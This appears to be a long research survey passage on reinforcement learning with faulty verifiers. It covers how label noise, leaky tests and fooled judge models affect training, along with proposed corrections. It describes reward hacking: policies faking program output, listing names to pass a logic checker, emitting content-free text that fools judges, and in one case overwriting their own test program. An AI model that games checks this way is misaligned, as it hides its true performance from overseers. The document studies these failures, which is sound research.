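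The "python" run collapsed because the policy wrote a Python program followed by a made-up output, instead of just adding the word to its usual solution. For the sum above, one response gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. The verifier rewarded this as much as a correct answer, and the policy stopped doing the arithmetic.

A very high false-negative rate did less damage. In one experiment the verifier rejected every answer in English, so it rejected nearly all correct responses at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo to add repeated English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both then improved at the task, though later than usual.

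### What makes a trigger harmful

To explain why "Certainly" and "python" had such different effects, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's *conditional advantage* as the average advantage of the responses that contain it, calculated with a perfect verifier. In the train example, correct rollouts have an advantage of +1.29 and wrong ones −0.77. A phrase that appears in two correct rollouts and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of (1.29 + 1.29 − 0.77) / 3 = +0.60. A positive value means that responses containing the phrase are correct more often than others.

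The researchers then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a verifier that accepted any response containing a particular three-word phrase. They measured each phrase's frequency and conditional advantage before training. The table gives four examples.

| Trigger phrase | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
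| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau, even if they were rare at first, because they became more common along with correct answers. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common and faded away if they were rare. The phrase "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt without ever answering.

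Gupta and Joshi say the damage follows the product of the two quantities. Egashira and colleagues give no such formula, and the four examples don't fit Gupta and Joshi's. The product is positive for "add the first" (72% final accuracy), slightly negative for "let me verify" (89%) and more negative for "reason step by" (2%). The rule is also untested for phrases that appear in fewer than 5% or more than 15% of responses at the start of training. To use it, a developer would need to know the trigger before training and have a trusted way to grade a sample of responses.

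Whether a trigger does harm also depends on the policy. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python", so the error that ruined the other two models had no effect on it. But it did worse than the others when the verifier accepted near misses. It collapsed at most tolerances, probably because it could already get close to the right answer and had little to learn from being rewarded for doing so.

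A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, either too high or too low, made fewer errors at the start of training than one that accepted both. Yet final accuracy was lower, especially for OLMo. One-sided errors push the policy towards overestimating or underestimating, whereas errors on both sides roughly balance.

The main patterns held over three repeats, with two other training algorithms and in a shorter run with OLMo3-32B.

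### Triggers that work only some of the time

In another test, "python" earned the undeserved reward with a fixed probability instead of every time. At 80%, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse. Qwen's accuracy fell at first but recovered after about step 100. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the trigger at all, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect verifier.

Gupta and Joshi say that the trigger rewarded half the time failed because its conditional advantage was too low. But conditional advantage uses the perfect verifier's rewards, so it doesn't depend on how often the faulty verifier rewards the trigger. A simpler explanation is that the trigger stopped being worth using. A wrong response containing "python" earns 0.5 on average, so a policy that answers more than half of the sums correctly earns more by doing the arithmetic. If the trigger always works,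 it earns 1, which is the most a correct answer can earn.

Egashira and colleagues also replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. When they used the perfect verifier in one step out of ten, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. In a run that would otherwise have collapsed, this only slowed the collapse, and they had to use the perfect verifier in every second step to prevent it. In most cases the policy kept writing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted every response and so had no effect on the policy, which learned only from the steps with the perfect verifier.

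### Answer keys made from the model's own mistakes

When a question's stored answer is wrong, training rewards the same wrong answer every time the question comes up. Zhu and Kang studied an extreme case in which every stored answer is one of the model's own mistakes. They took the dataset of supposedly wrong answers described earlier and removed the 16.4% that were in fact correct, which left 12,769 problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that had given those answers, on these problems with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty.

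When every label was wrong, accuracy was 9.0 points lower than with clean labels on MATH-500, 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 points lower on AMC, another competition. The average drop in accuracy grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%. The model trained only on wrong labels did no better than one rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. With several attempts per problem, its solve rate was up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model's.

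The model already tended to give the wrong answers used as labels, so its average training reward was about two and a half times as high as with correct labels. Its responses were also shorter, averaging 932 tokens on AIME, compared with 1,343 after clean training.

These results weaken an earlier finding that training is robust to wrong labels. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the dataset, had found that, on MATH-500, a model trained on the supposedly wrong labels scored within 5 points of one trained on clean labels. But about one in six of the supposedly wrong labels was correct, so the model had received some accurate rewards. With those correct labels removed, the gap was 9 points, and the model improved no more than it could have from a formatting reward.

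Zhu and Kang go too far when they also call the other findings of robustness invalid. Lv and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-7B tolerated random flips on 40% of questions, and mislabelled answers in a different dataset don't affect that result. Zhu and Kang object that real verifiers apply fixed rules and don't flip verdicts at random. This limits how far the result applies to real verifiers but doesn't make it wrong. Zhu and Kang's own mathematics experiments used only one model.

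The loss was smaller than the theory of random errors would predict, given that J is negative for every question with a wrong key. The theory treats each question separately, but the tests used new questions, and a policy that learns a plausible wrong answer to one problem may still reason correctly about another.

Random numbers used as labels did more harm than the model's own mistakes. In Zhu and Kang's experiments with random labels, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. Part of the reason may be that the update strongly reinforces whatever led to a lucky guess. If only one of 16 rollouts matches a random label, its advantage is +3.87.

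Zhu and Kang also studied ordinary human errors in BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries. They checked 600 training examples and corrected 372 (62%). Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected examples than after training on the originals. This experiment is more realistic than the mathematics one, and it suggests that the losses aren't limited to small models or artificial labels.

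### Wrong answers the policy can't produce

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong label *active* if the policy can produce it and *inactive* if it can't. Training on an active label rewards the wrong answer and makes it more likely. If the label is inactive, every rollout gets a reward of 0, so the policy learns nothing from the question.

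They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems with GRPO. For inactive labels they used strings that the model was unlikely to write. For active labels they used wrong answers from the policy's rollouts during training, so these labels changed as the policy's mistakes changed. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge. The untrained model scored 24.8% on the mathematics benchmarks and 27.7% on the other three.

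| Wrong labels | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other subjects, inactive | Other subjects, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% | 60.9% | 56.8% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% | 58.0% | 52.6% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% | 57.2% | 49.1% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% | 54.7% | 46.7% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% | 51.8% | 25.8% |

Active labels did more harm than inactive ones at every rate. On mathematics, the difference was less than 2 points at rates from 30% to 70%, but it was 14.5 points at 90%, where the model trained on active labels ended below its starting level. J can explain this drop. With 90% inactive labels, the verifier rejects 90% of correct responses and accepts no wrong ones, so J is 0.1. With 90% active labels, J is negative if more than 11% of the wrong responses to the questions with active labels match the label.

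On subjects other than mathematics, active labels lower scores by 4 to 8 points more than inactive labels do, even at the lower rates, so a test on mathematics alone would have missed much of the damage.

Yang and colleagues also found that early in training the policy improved at a similar pace on questions with right and wrong labels, and that progress on the wrongly labelled questions fell behind only later. They attribute the early progress on those questions to shared parameters, since learning from correctly labelled questions also helps on the others. They used this early progress to repair labels during training. If the policy's most common answer to a question kept becoming more common and had also been its usual answer before, that answer replaced the label. The repairs raised mathematics scores by an average of 3.6 points with inactive labels and 3.9 with active ones. With 90%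 active labels, the run with repairs reached 25.1%, about the same as the untrained model.

### The same wrong answer on many questions

If a verifier accepts the same wrong answer on many questions, shared parameters can also spread the mistake, because learning that answer on one question makes it more likely on the rest. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a very small model, of about 100,000 parameters, that multiplied single digits. The task had only 64 questions and 100 possible answers, so they could calculate the probability of every response exactly.

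For each question, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer, so the false-positive rate was always 1 in 99. The researchers varied only how many questions had the same accepted wrong answer. Before training, the model was right 44% of the time, and about 13% of its accepted responses were wrong.

When each question had its own accepted wrong answer, training reduced the share of accepted responses that were wrong to 2.5%, and accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 questions shared the same accepted wrong answer, the wrong share averaged 16.0% and accuracy averaged 84.0%, though the ten repeats varied widely. The contrast was larger with GRPO: the wrong share fell by 10 percentage points when the accepted wrong answers all differed and rose by 66 percentage points when they were all the same.

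A simplified calculation gives the reason. Let u be the share of questions on which the verifier accepts a particular wrong answer, and V the share of all responses that it accepts. Subtracting the average reward gives this answer an advantage of 1 − V where the verifier accepts it and −V where the verifier rejects it. If the model gives the answer equally often on every question, the average push is:

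u × (1 − V) − (1 − u) × V = u − V

The wrong answer therefore becomes more likely only if the share of questions on which the verifier accepts it (u) is larger than the verifier's overall acceptance rate (V). As the policy improves, V rises and fewer wrong answers meet this condition. The actual turning points differed from u = V, partly because the model gave some wrong answers mostly on the questions where the verifier accepted them. Li and colleagues also gave each question its own copy of the model, so that nothing learned on one question could affect another. The effect of sharing a wrong answer then almost disappeared.

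They also compared two repairs to a verifier that accepted two wrong answers per question, one common to all questions and one specific to each. The first repair made the verifier reject the common answer, and the second made it reject the 64 specific answers. Both repairs eliminate the same number of errors, but accuracy after training was 98.7% with the first and 90.9% with the second. With a larger learning rate, the difference grew from 8 to 38 points.

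At the two largest learning rates, even wrong answers that the verifier accepted on only one question became more common. The researchers had also taught the model the wrong answers before training, whereas a real policy would have to find them. It is uncertain how far these results apply to language models, where wrong answers to different questions are more likely to share a habit than to be the same string.

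### "Good enough" and "destructive"

Gupta and Joshi explain the apparent contradiction between two papers' titles by pointing out that the papers studied different kinds of noise. Plesner and colleagues' title describes an imperfect verifier as "good enough", while Zhu and Kang's describes noisy data as "destructive". Plesner and colleagues flipped rewards at random, with new flips each time a problem came up, and they say their experiments don't show robustness to persistent errors. Zhu and Kang used fixed labels that matched the model's own mistakes.

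The difference in error rates explains at least as much of the disagreement. "Good enough" refers mainly to flip rates of up to 20% or 30%, while the largest losses behind "destructive" come from training on labels that are all wrong. At a 10% error rate, the two studies found losses of 0.6 and 1.5 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At 50%, random flips seem to do more harm than wrong labels. Plesner and colleagues' model did substantially worse with random flips than after clean training, while Zhu and Kang's results with wrong labels were mostly 3 to 7 points below those from clean training.

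The sizes of these losses aren't directly comparable because the tasks and models differ. But flips do worse than wrong labels at 50% because flipping half of all verdicts makes J zero, while making half of the labels wrong usually leaves it positive. Plesner and colleagues treat a loss of about 2 points as tolerable, while Zhu and Kang cite even small losses as evidence that no level of noise is safe.

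### Does the pattern matter more than the rate?

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. Several of these experiments support that conclusion. A verifier that rejected nearly all correct answers only delayed learning, while one that accepted "python" destroyed the policy's ability. Accepting near misses on one side of the right answer did more harm than accepting them on both sides, even though it produced fewer errors at first. Li and colleagues varied the number of questions sharing a wrong answer and the false-positive rate, both over an eightfold range. The number of questions explained 43% of the variation in one measure of how far the policy shifted towards wrong answers, and the false-positive rate explained 12%.

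Other results show that the rate also matters a great deal. In Yang and colleagues' mathematics results, raising the share of inactive labels from 10% to 30% lowered performance by 5.8 points, a larger drop than switching from inactive to active labels caused at any rate between 30% and 70%. In a more precise version of their claim, Gupta and Joshi say that structure determines the type of outcome and rate determines how severe it is. The "python" experiment contradicts this version, because lowering the trigger's success rate from 100% to 50% changed the outcome from collapse to a slight delay.

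The evidence suggests that an error rate measured before training is a poor guide to the outcome when the policy can change that rate, as it can by learning to exploit false positives. The rate is still one of the best guides available for errors that the policy can't exploit.

Even this claim is based on few settings. Gupta and Joshi took the distinction between random and systematic errors from one controlled study of arithmetic by Egashira and colleagues, and applied it to the rest of the literature. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* adds that Egashira and colleagues introduced errors deliberately, whereas deployed test suites already contain them.

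## Training runs with the real errors of real verifiers

Researchers who plant an error in a verifier can choose one that the policy is likely to find. The errors already present in test suites, answer checkers and judging models may be rarer or less useful to a policy. Several studies trained models with unaltered verifiers of these kinds and tracked true accuracy with a second check. The natural errors barely affected accuracy in some runs, but in others the policy stopped solving problems.

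### Leaky tests that inflated the reward

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP problems with GRPO, using eight rollouts per group and no KL penalty. Five runs rewarded programs that passed MBPP's original tests, about three per problem. Five other runs with the same random seeds used the EvalPlus project's extra tests instead, about 105 per problem. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the analysis before seeing the data, and measured true accuracy as the share of programs that passed the extra tests on 292 problems outside the training set.

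Over 400 steps, the average training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests, but final accuracy on new problems was 0.20 points lower. The upper confidence limit for the loss was 0.75 points, half of the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as tolerable. However, both kinds of training raised accuracy by only about 2 points, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the gain.

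False positives did not become more common during training. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 15.3% before training, 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang also examined 11 wrong outputs that kept earning rewards. Nine were at least as common among the accepted false positives of untrained models, so training had not introduced them. The 55 confirmed wrong programs with the most persistent error were all different, so the policy had not settled on one program that passed.

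Two other small models, one from DeepSeek and a Llama model from Meta, showed the same concentration of false positives on problems with weak tests. Zhang then trained both for 800 steps with three seeds each, and again the share of false positives didn't grow. This result is firmer for the DeepSeek model, because the experiment could reliably detect a rise of about 3.4 points. With the Llama model, it would probably have missed a rise of 4 points.

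These runs were also very small. The reported counts imply 16 rollouts, covering two problems, per step, so each problem came up about three times in a 400-step run and about six times in an 800-step run. Any particular wrong program therefore had few chances to become more common.

### A logic checker that accepts lists

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a false positive that did spread. The task describes some trains and their cars, says which trains go east, and asks for a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The ordinary checker tests only whether the answer gives the right direction for each train in the question, so a policy can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

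The researchers built a second checker to catch such lists. It renames every train and car before testing the answer, which breaks a list of names but not a rule about red cars. They trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps, one with each checker, and scored both copies with both checkers.

In the run trained with the ordinary checker, the ordinary and stricter scores rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept rising while the stricter one levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the run trained with the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero. There was only one run with each checker, but the runs differed only in the checker, so this is good evidence that the ordinary checker caused the shortcut.

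Helff and colleagues also tested released models on 1,000 of these tasks. GPT-5-nano used the shortcut on 184 of the 250 hardest, while GPT-5 used it on one. Helff and colleagues conclude that such shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, because the models they classed as trained without it never used them. The Olmo results make this less certain, because both Olmo-3 models had RLVR training and never used the shortcut, while Olmo-3.1, which had more RLVR training, used it on 13 tasks. The classification of OpenAI's models is also based on a presumption about how the company trained them.

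### Judging models in mathematics training

Huang and colleagues compared verifiers in full training runs with Qwen2.5-7B and GRPO. One run used only Math-Verify, the rule-based checker. The others used hybrid verifiers, in which a language model rechecked answers that Math-Verify had rejected. To estimate the true reward independently, they had GPT-4o compare responses to 1,000 training questions with the reference answers at each checkpoint.

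One judge was an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The researchers also fine-tuned a copy of it on about 20,000 verification examples and tried general-verifier, a judge trained by another team. The table gives the score at each run's best checkpoint. The first two columns are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the last is accuracy on GPQA science questions.

| Verifier | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Skywork-OR1 | Trained on science questions |
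|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0% | 41.0% | 36.4% |
| Math-Verify | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| Math-Verify and the ordinary judge | 57.3% | – | – |
| Math-Verify and general-verifier | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |
| Math-Verify and the fine-tuned judge | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |

The policy exploited only the fine-tuned judge. On DeepScaleR, the training reward jumped at about step 450 while GPT-4o's estimate fell steeply, and benchmark accuracy collapsed. Most of the responses that fooled the judge had no mathematical content. The two rewards diverged at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and step 200 on the science questions. The table gives each run's best checkpoint, so it understates the damage by the end of training.

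Math-Verify's reward stayed close to GPT-4o's estimate throughout, but its best score on DeepScaleR was 2.3 points below that of the hybrid with the ordinary judge. This fits the audits that found rules seldom accept wrong answers but often reject correct ones.

Another run used xVerify, a judge that gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning. On a scale from 0 to 1, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's estimate, and the policy reached 21.7% on AIME 2024 with no decline late in training. Huang and colleagues suggest that a policy has more opportunities to mislead a judge that writes out its reasoning. They report no repeated runs for any of these verifiers.

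### How often policies collapsed

*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) gives a better idea of how often collapse happens because it repeated the same training with ten seeds on each of two mathematics datasets, MATH and GSM8K. The reward came from a language model judge that answered only yes or no. Gupta and Joshi report that five of the ten runs on MATH collapsed, and their account implies that three on GSM8K did too. Across all 20 runs, the judge accepted 13,190 wrong responses, 88% of which had no content.

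The change can be sudden. One policy wrote coherent solutions until step 149. Its responses then shortened rapidly, and by step 170 it had stopped writing solutions.

Gupta and Joshi report that 94% of a policy's outputs turned into the same stock phrase when it was trained with the judge that Zhao and colleagues studied. They also describe a run in which a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. That run rewarded whole responses using a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps. In training with Plesner and colleagues' small judge, true accuracy stopped improving early but did not collapse.

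### Why some false positives spread

The list of train names and the content-free responses are each rewarded on many questions, so almost any update can reinforce them. A wrong program for one MBPP problem gets no reward on the next, and Zhang's policy saw each problem only a few times, so there were few chances to reinforce any one wrong program.

In Li, Pandey and Chen's simplified calculation, too, a wrong response that the verifier accepts on every question becomes more common as long as the verifier still rejects some other responses.

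The small size of Zhang's runs can't be the whole explanation. Each 400-step run produced about 6,400 responses. The 20 runs in *AdvJudge-Zero* produced 8,000 each, and eight of them collapsed.

Effort probably matters too, because a policy that lists names or writes nothing doesn't have to solve the problem, whereas the wrong MBPP programs were mostly real attempts to solve it and about as hard to write as correct ones. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so some updates to Zhang's policy rewarded only programs that failed the extra tests. The share of such programs still did not grow.

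Models take shortcuts more often when correct answers are rare. The released models that Helff and colleagues tested took a total of about 40 shortcuts in the easier half of the difficulty levels and about 460 in the harder half. During training on a hard question, a shortcut may be the only response in its group to earn a reward, which gives it a very large advantage.

The policy also has to exploit the error at least once before training can reinforce doing so. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, policies could overwrite the program that tested their answers, but only two of eight models learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. Huang and colleagues think their policy did not exploit the ordinary judge because the policy was too weak, but the same starting policy found content-free responses that fooled the fine-tuned judge. Chance is at least as plausible an explanation,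 because in *AdvJudge-Zero* the same set-up collapsed with some seeds but not others.

All these explanations come from comparing studies with different tasks, models and algorithms. None of the studies varied the breadth, effort or rarity of a natural error while holding the rest constant.

### Does accuracy measured beforehand predict the outcome?

In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of judges on 2,000 responses that people had checked. The judges had access to the reference answers. Half of the responses are correct, so J = 2 × accuracy − 1. They then used four language models as judges to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO, and tested the policy on three mathematics benchmarks. The last column of the table follows Gupta and Joshi's summary of the results.

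| Judge | Accuracy beforehand | J | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61% | 0.22 | Worse than before |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81% | 0.62 | Worse than before |
| Qwen3-4B | 92% | 0.84 | Better |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95% | 0.90 | Better |

The judges' accuracy predicted whether the policy improved, but this pattern is based on only four judges, none with an accuracy between 81% and 92%. The accuracy threshold could be quite different for another policy or dataset.

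The result for Qwen3-1.7B also conflicts with the theory of random errors. In that theory, a judge with a J of 0.62 should slow learning but not reverse it. The judge may have made more errors on the policy's responses than on the benchmark, or the policy may have learned to exploit the judge. Yan and colleagues attribute the result to inaccurate rewards but did not test for exploitation.

Overall accuracy also doesn't distinguish false positives from false negatives. Math-Verify scored 67% on the same benchmark, partly because it did little better than chance on multiple-choice and text answers. Yet training with Math-Verify raised the average mathematics score of Huang and colleagues' policy from 41.0% to 55.0%. The questions and policies differed between the benchmark and the training run, but a checker that errs mostly by rejecting correct answers evidently can be safer to train with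 than one would expect from its accuracy.

Small differences in verifier accuracy did not predict training results in Huang and colleagues' runs. On a sample of DeepScaleR answers, the hybrid verifier with the ordinary judge had 98.6% precision and 96.8% recall, and the hybrid with the fine-tuned judge had 98.3% precision and 97.3% recall. Training with the ordinary-judge hybrid gave the best result on that dataset, but training with the fine-tuned one collapsed.

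Testing judges on inputs designed to fool them gives some of the missing information. One type of content-free input fooled the fine-tuned judge in 29.5% of cases, the ordinary judge in 23.6% and xVerify in 0.2%. Such a test would have identified xVerify as the safest of the three, but it would not have shown that the policy would exploit only one of the other two. Gupta and Joshi describe a process reward model that withstood a more technical kind of attack, yet a policy trained with it still learned to exploit it. When researchers rephrased that policy's responses, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared.

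### What runs with natural errors cannot show

An ordinary training run has no second check on correctness. Moya and colleagues proved that its record of rewards and responses can't rule out that the verifier accepted wrong responses. A smoothly rising reward is therefore no evidence that the verifier is sound.

A second check can also be wrong. In Huang and colleagues' training runs, as in their audit, GPT-4o's judgements relied on the answer key being correct. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, a review of all 2,821 apparent false positives from the Qwen runs confirmed only 47.6% as wrong programs. Many of the rest failed because of faults in the extra tests. Zhang used those tests to train one group of models and to score both groups. This probably favoured the group trained on them, so the tiny difference in accuracy is stronger evidence that training on the extra tests helped little.

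Replacing one real verifier with another usually changes several things at once. Adding a judge to Math-Verify lowers the false-negative rate but also introduces new false positives, so the 2.3-point gain is the net effect of both. Helff and colleagues came closest to isolating a single natural error, because their two checkers differed only in the renaming. Experiments with planted errors are still better for establishing what a particular error does, and runs with natural errors show whether it matters in practice.

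One healthy run is weak evidence that a verifier is safe. If training with a judge collapses 40% of the time, as it did in *AdvJudge-Zero*, a single run will look healthy 60% of the time, and three runs will all look healthy 22% of the time. A run can also end too early to show a collapse, as a run stopped at step 400 would have on DeepScaleR.

The evidence is also limited to training on mathematics, science questions, short Python programs and logic puzzles. Gupta and Joshi found no training study of verifier errors in agent tasks, such as repairing whole software projects, although audits have found many faults in the tests for those tasks.

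## What changes when the errors are corrected

If a model trains better once researchers remove a verifier error, the error was harming training, and the size of the improvement shows roughly how much. In Zhang's programming experiment, stricter tests barely changed final accuracy, so the leaks in the original tests did that policy little harm. Other researchers have adjusted rewards for known error rates, added a second verifier, or audited accepted responses and used the results to change the update.

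### Rescaling the reward

The *backward correction* uses both error rates. It replaces the verifier's reward r, which is 1 or 0, with:

corrected reward = (r − false-positive rate) / J

Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of correct ones, so J is 0.7. After the correction, an accepted response gets a reward of 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. Correct responses then average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 and wrong ones average 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, the same rewards a perfect verifier would give.

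The corrected rewards are right only on average, though, and averaging out the noise takes more responses as J shrinks, because the gap between the rewards for accepted and rejected responses is 1/J. With 40% false positives and 50% false negatives, J is 1 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.1, so an accepted response gets +6 and a rejected one gets −4. Wrong responses still average 0, but the standard deviation of their rewards rises from 0.43 to 4.9, so averaging out the noise takes about 130 times as many responses.

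Mistakes in the estimated error rates also matter more when J is small. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the rates of two reward models from about 1,500 labelled examples, a fifth of the GSM8K training set. By their bound, this sample size puts the estimate of J within about 0.11 of the true value with 95% confidence. That is at most 18% of J for one model and 24% for the other, but if J were 0.1, the estimate could have the wrong sign.

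Ordinary GRPO cancels the backward correction because adding the same number to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the advantages. Dr. GRPO, the variant that El Mansouri and colleagues mostly used, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it keeps the change of scale. In their GRPO version, they divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that a perfect verifier would have produced. To estimate it, they subtract the variance due to verifier errors from the variance of the corrected rewards. For the example verifier and a policy that is right 40% of the time, this gives 0.48 − 0.24 = 0.24, the variance of error-free rewards.

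With Dr. GRPO, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J, so it can't change which rollouts an update favours. It only increases the reward's weight relative to the KL penalty. A developer might get much the same benefit by weakening the penalty, without estimating any error rates.

The correction helped in all the Dr. GRPO runs with random flips. On MATH, it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 39.5% to 45.2% at a J of 0.7, recovering 44% of the accuracy lost to the noise, and from 24.9% to 31.6% at a J of 0.3, recovering 25%. The table gives the results with real reward models on school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (APPS).

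| Policy | Reward model | J | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (programming) | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (programming) | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 8.6% | 8.7% |

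The largest gain is 6.7 points, but another result from El Mansouri and colleagues suggests that accuracy varies widely between runs by chance. They also trained with ordinary GRPO on the rescaled rewards without adjusting the standard deviation. By their algebra, this should give the same advantages as uncorrected training, but with one reward model, accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 76.5% for uncorrected training. They take the drop as evidence that the adjustment is necessary. Unless the runs differed in some other way, the drop is more likely to be chance, and at 3.7 points it is larger than four of the six gains in the table. Still, all six differences are positive, which chance alone would rarely produce.

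### Using the false-negative rate alone

The *forward correction* of Cai and colleagues gives each response a weight, which multiplies its contribution to the update. Suitable weights are:

- accepted response: false-negative rate
- rejected response: −(1 − false-negative rate)

For the example verifier, the weights are +0.2 and −0.8. Correct responses receive an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and wrong ones receive 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J. On average, the update penalizes only wrong responses, and the probability they lose goes to correct ones. The update points in the same direction as one with a perfect verifier, but is 0.7 times as large.

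The false-positive rate affects the size of the average update but doesn't appear in the weights, so the developer doesn't need to know it. The weights always differ by 1, so they don't grow as J shrinks. Cai and colleagues found that the forward correction learned faster than the backward one and stayed stable under heavier noise. According to Gupta and Joshi, both corrections come after group normalisation, which would otherwise cancel them.

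Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by sending about 10% of the rule-based checker's rejections to a small language model. Suppose the checker accepts 320 responses, all correct, and rejects 680. If the model finds 8 correct responses in a sample of 68 rejections, there are probably about 80 among all 680, and the estimated rate is 80/(80 + 320) = 20%.

When the verifier's false negatives depended on the format of the answer, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, Gupta and Joshi report gains of only 1.2 to 2.8 points over training with a rule-based reward, probably because there was less lost performance to recover. The rule-based checker that Cai and colleagues measured on MATH-500 had a J of about 0.90, and the theory of random errors predicts only slightly slower learning at that level.

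### Why rescaling can't repair a wrong answer key

Both corrections apply the same error rates to every question. Suppose half of the answer keys are right and the verifier makes no mistakes on those questions, so J is 1. On the other half, the key contains the policy's usual mistake. The verifier rejects every correct response to these questions and accepts 30% of the wrong ones, so J is −0.3. The average J is 0.35, and dividing by it makes the updates 2.9 times as large on both halves. The policy then learns both the right answers and the wrong ones faster.

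Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on labels like these, half of which were the model's own wrong answers. Even with the true error rates supplied, the correction did not consistently improve on plain GRPO. The result was similar for human errors in database queries. Models trained with the correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than models trained on examples whose errors had been fixed, and GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the correction than without it.

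Fixing such errors requires knowing which labels are wrong, and a developer who knows that can replace them. Yang and colleagues therefore repair the labels of individual questions. Rescaling also can't correct exploitable false positives, because a wrong response that contains the word "python" still has a positive advantage after any positive rescaling.

### A second opinion on rejected answers

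A second verifier can correct individual verdicts. Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, to recheck answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. They argue that false negatives deprive the policy of informative signal, and found that training with TinyV was faster and reached higher final accuracy. Gupta and Joshi reported the gain as 2.6 to 2.8 points, with 6% more time per training step. Huang and colleagues' hybrid verifier, which also rechecks rejections, added 2.3 points but took 25.7% more training time.

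These gains are net effects. TinyV can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it also adds false positives, and Xu and colleagues don't report how many. The false negatives may therefore have lowered performance by more than 2.8 points.

A verifier that is more accurate on a fixed set of answers doesn't guarantee a larger gain from training. The judge xVerify is far more accurate than Math-Verify, but training with its rewards improved on Math-Verify by only 0.8 points. One reason is that the policy adapts to the verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained with Math-Verify learned to put their answers in the box it searches for, so many of the mistakes that lower its accuracy on a fixed sample become rare during training.

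Comparing rollouts within a group also reduces the effect of many false negatives. If a checker accepts five of six correct rollouts, the update still favours correct responses, and accepting the sixth would change little. A second check matters most when the first has rejected every correct rollout in a group. In Xin's study, switching between rule-based checkers changed the sign of an advantage in fewer than 1% of groups.

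Removing exploitable false positives can have a much larger effect. In the *AdvJudge-Zero* experiments, the researchers fine-tuned the judge to reject the inputs that had fooled it. The average number of wrong responses it accepted in a run fell from 655 to 42. Gupta and Joshi report that the fine-tuning prevented all eight collapses, which is strong evidence that the false positives had caused them. A new search still found inputs that fooled the fine-tuned judges in about 9% to 31% of cases.

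### Using audits to change the update

Moya and colleagues proved that the training record alone can't guarantee fewer false positives without a loss of correct responses, so they add audits that reveal whether an accepted response is correct. They don't need to audit rejected responses, because they assume that the verifier never rejects a correct one.

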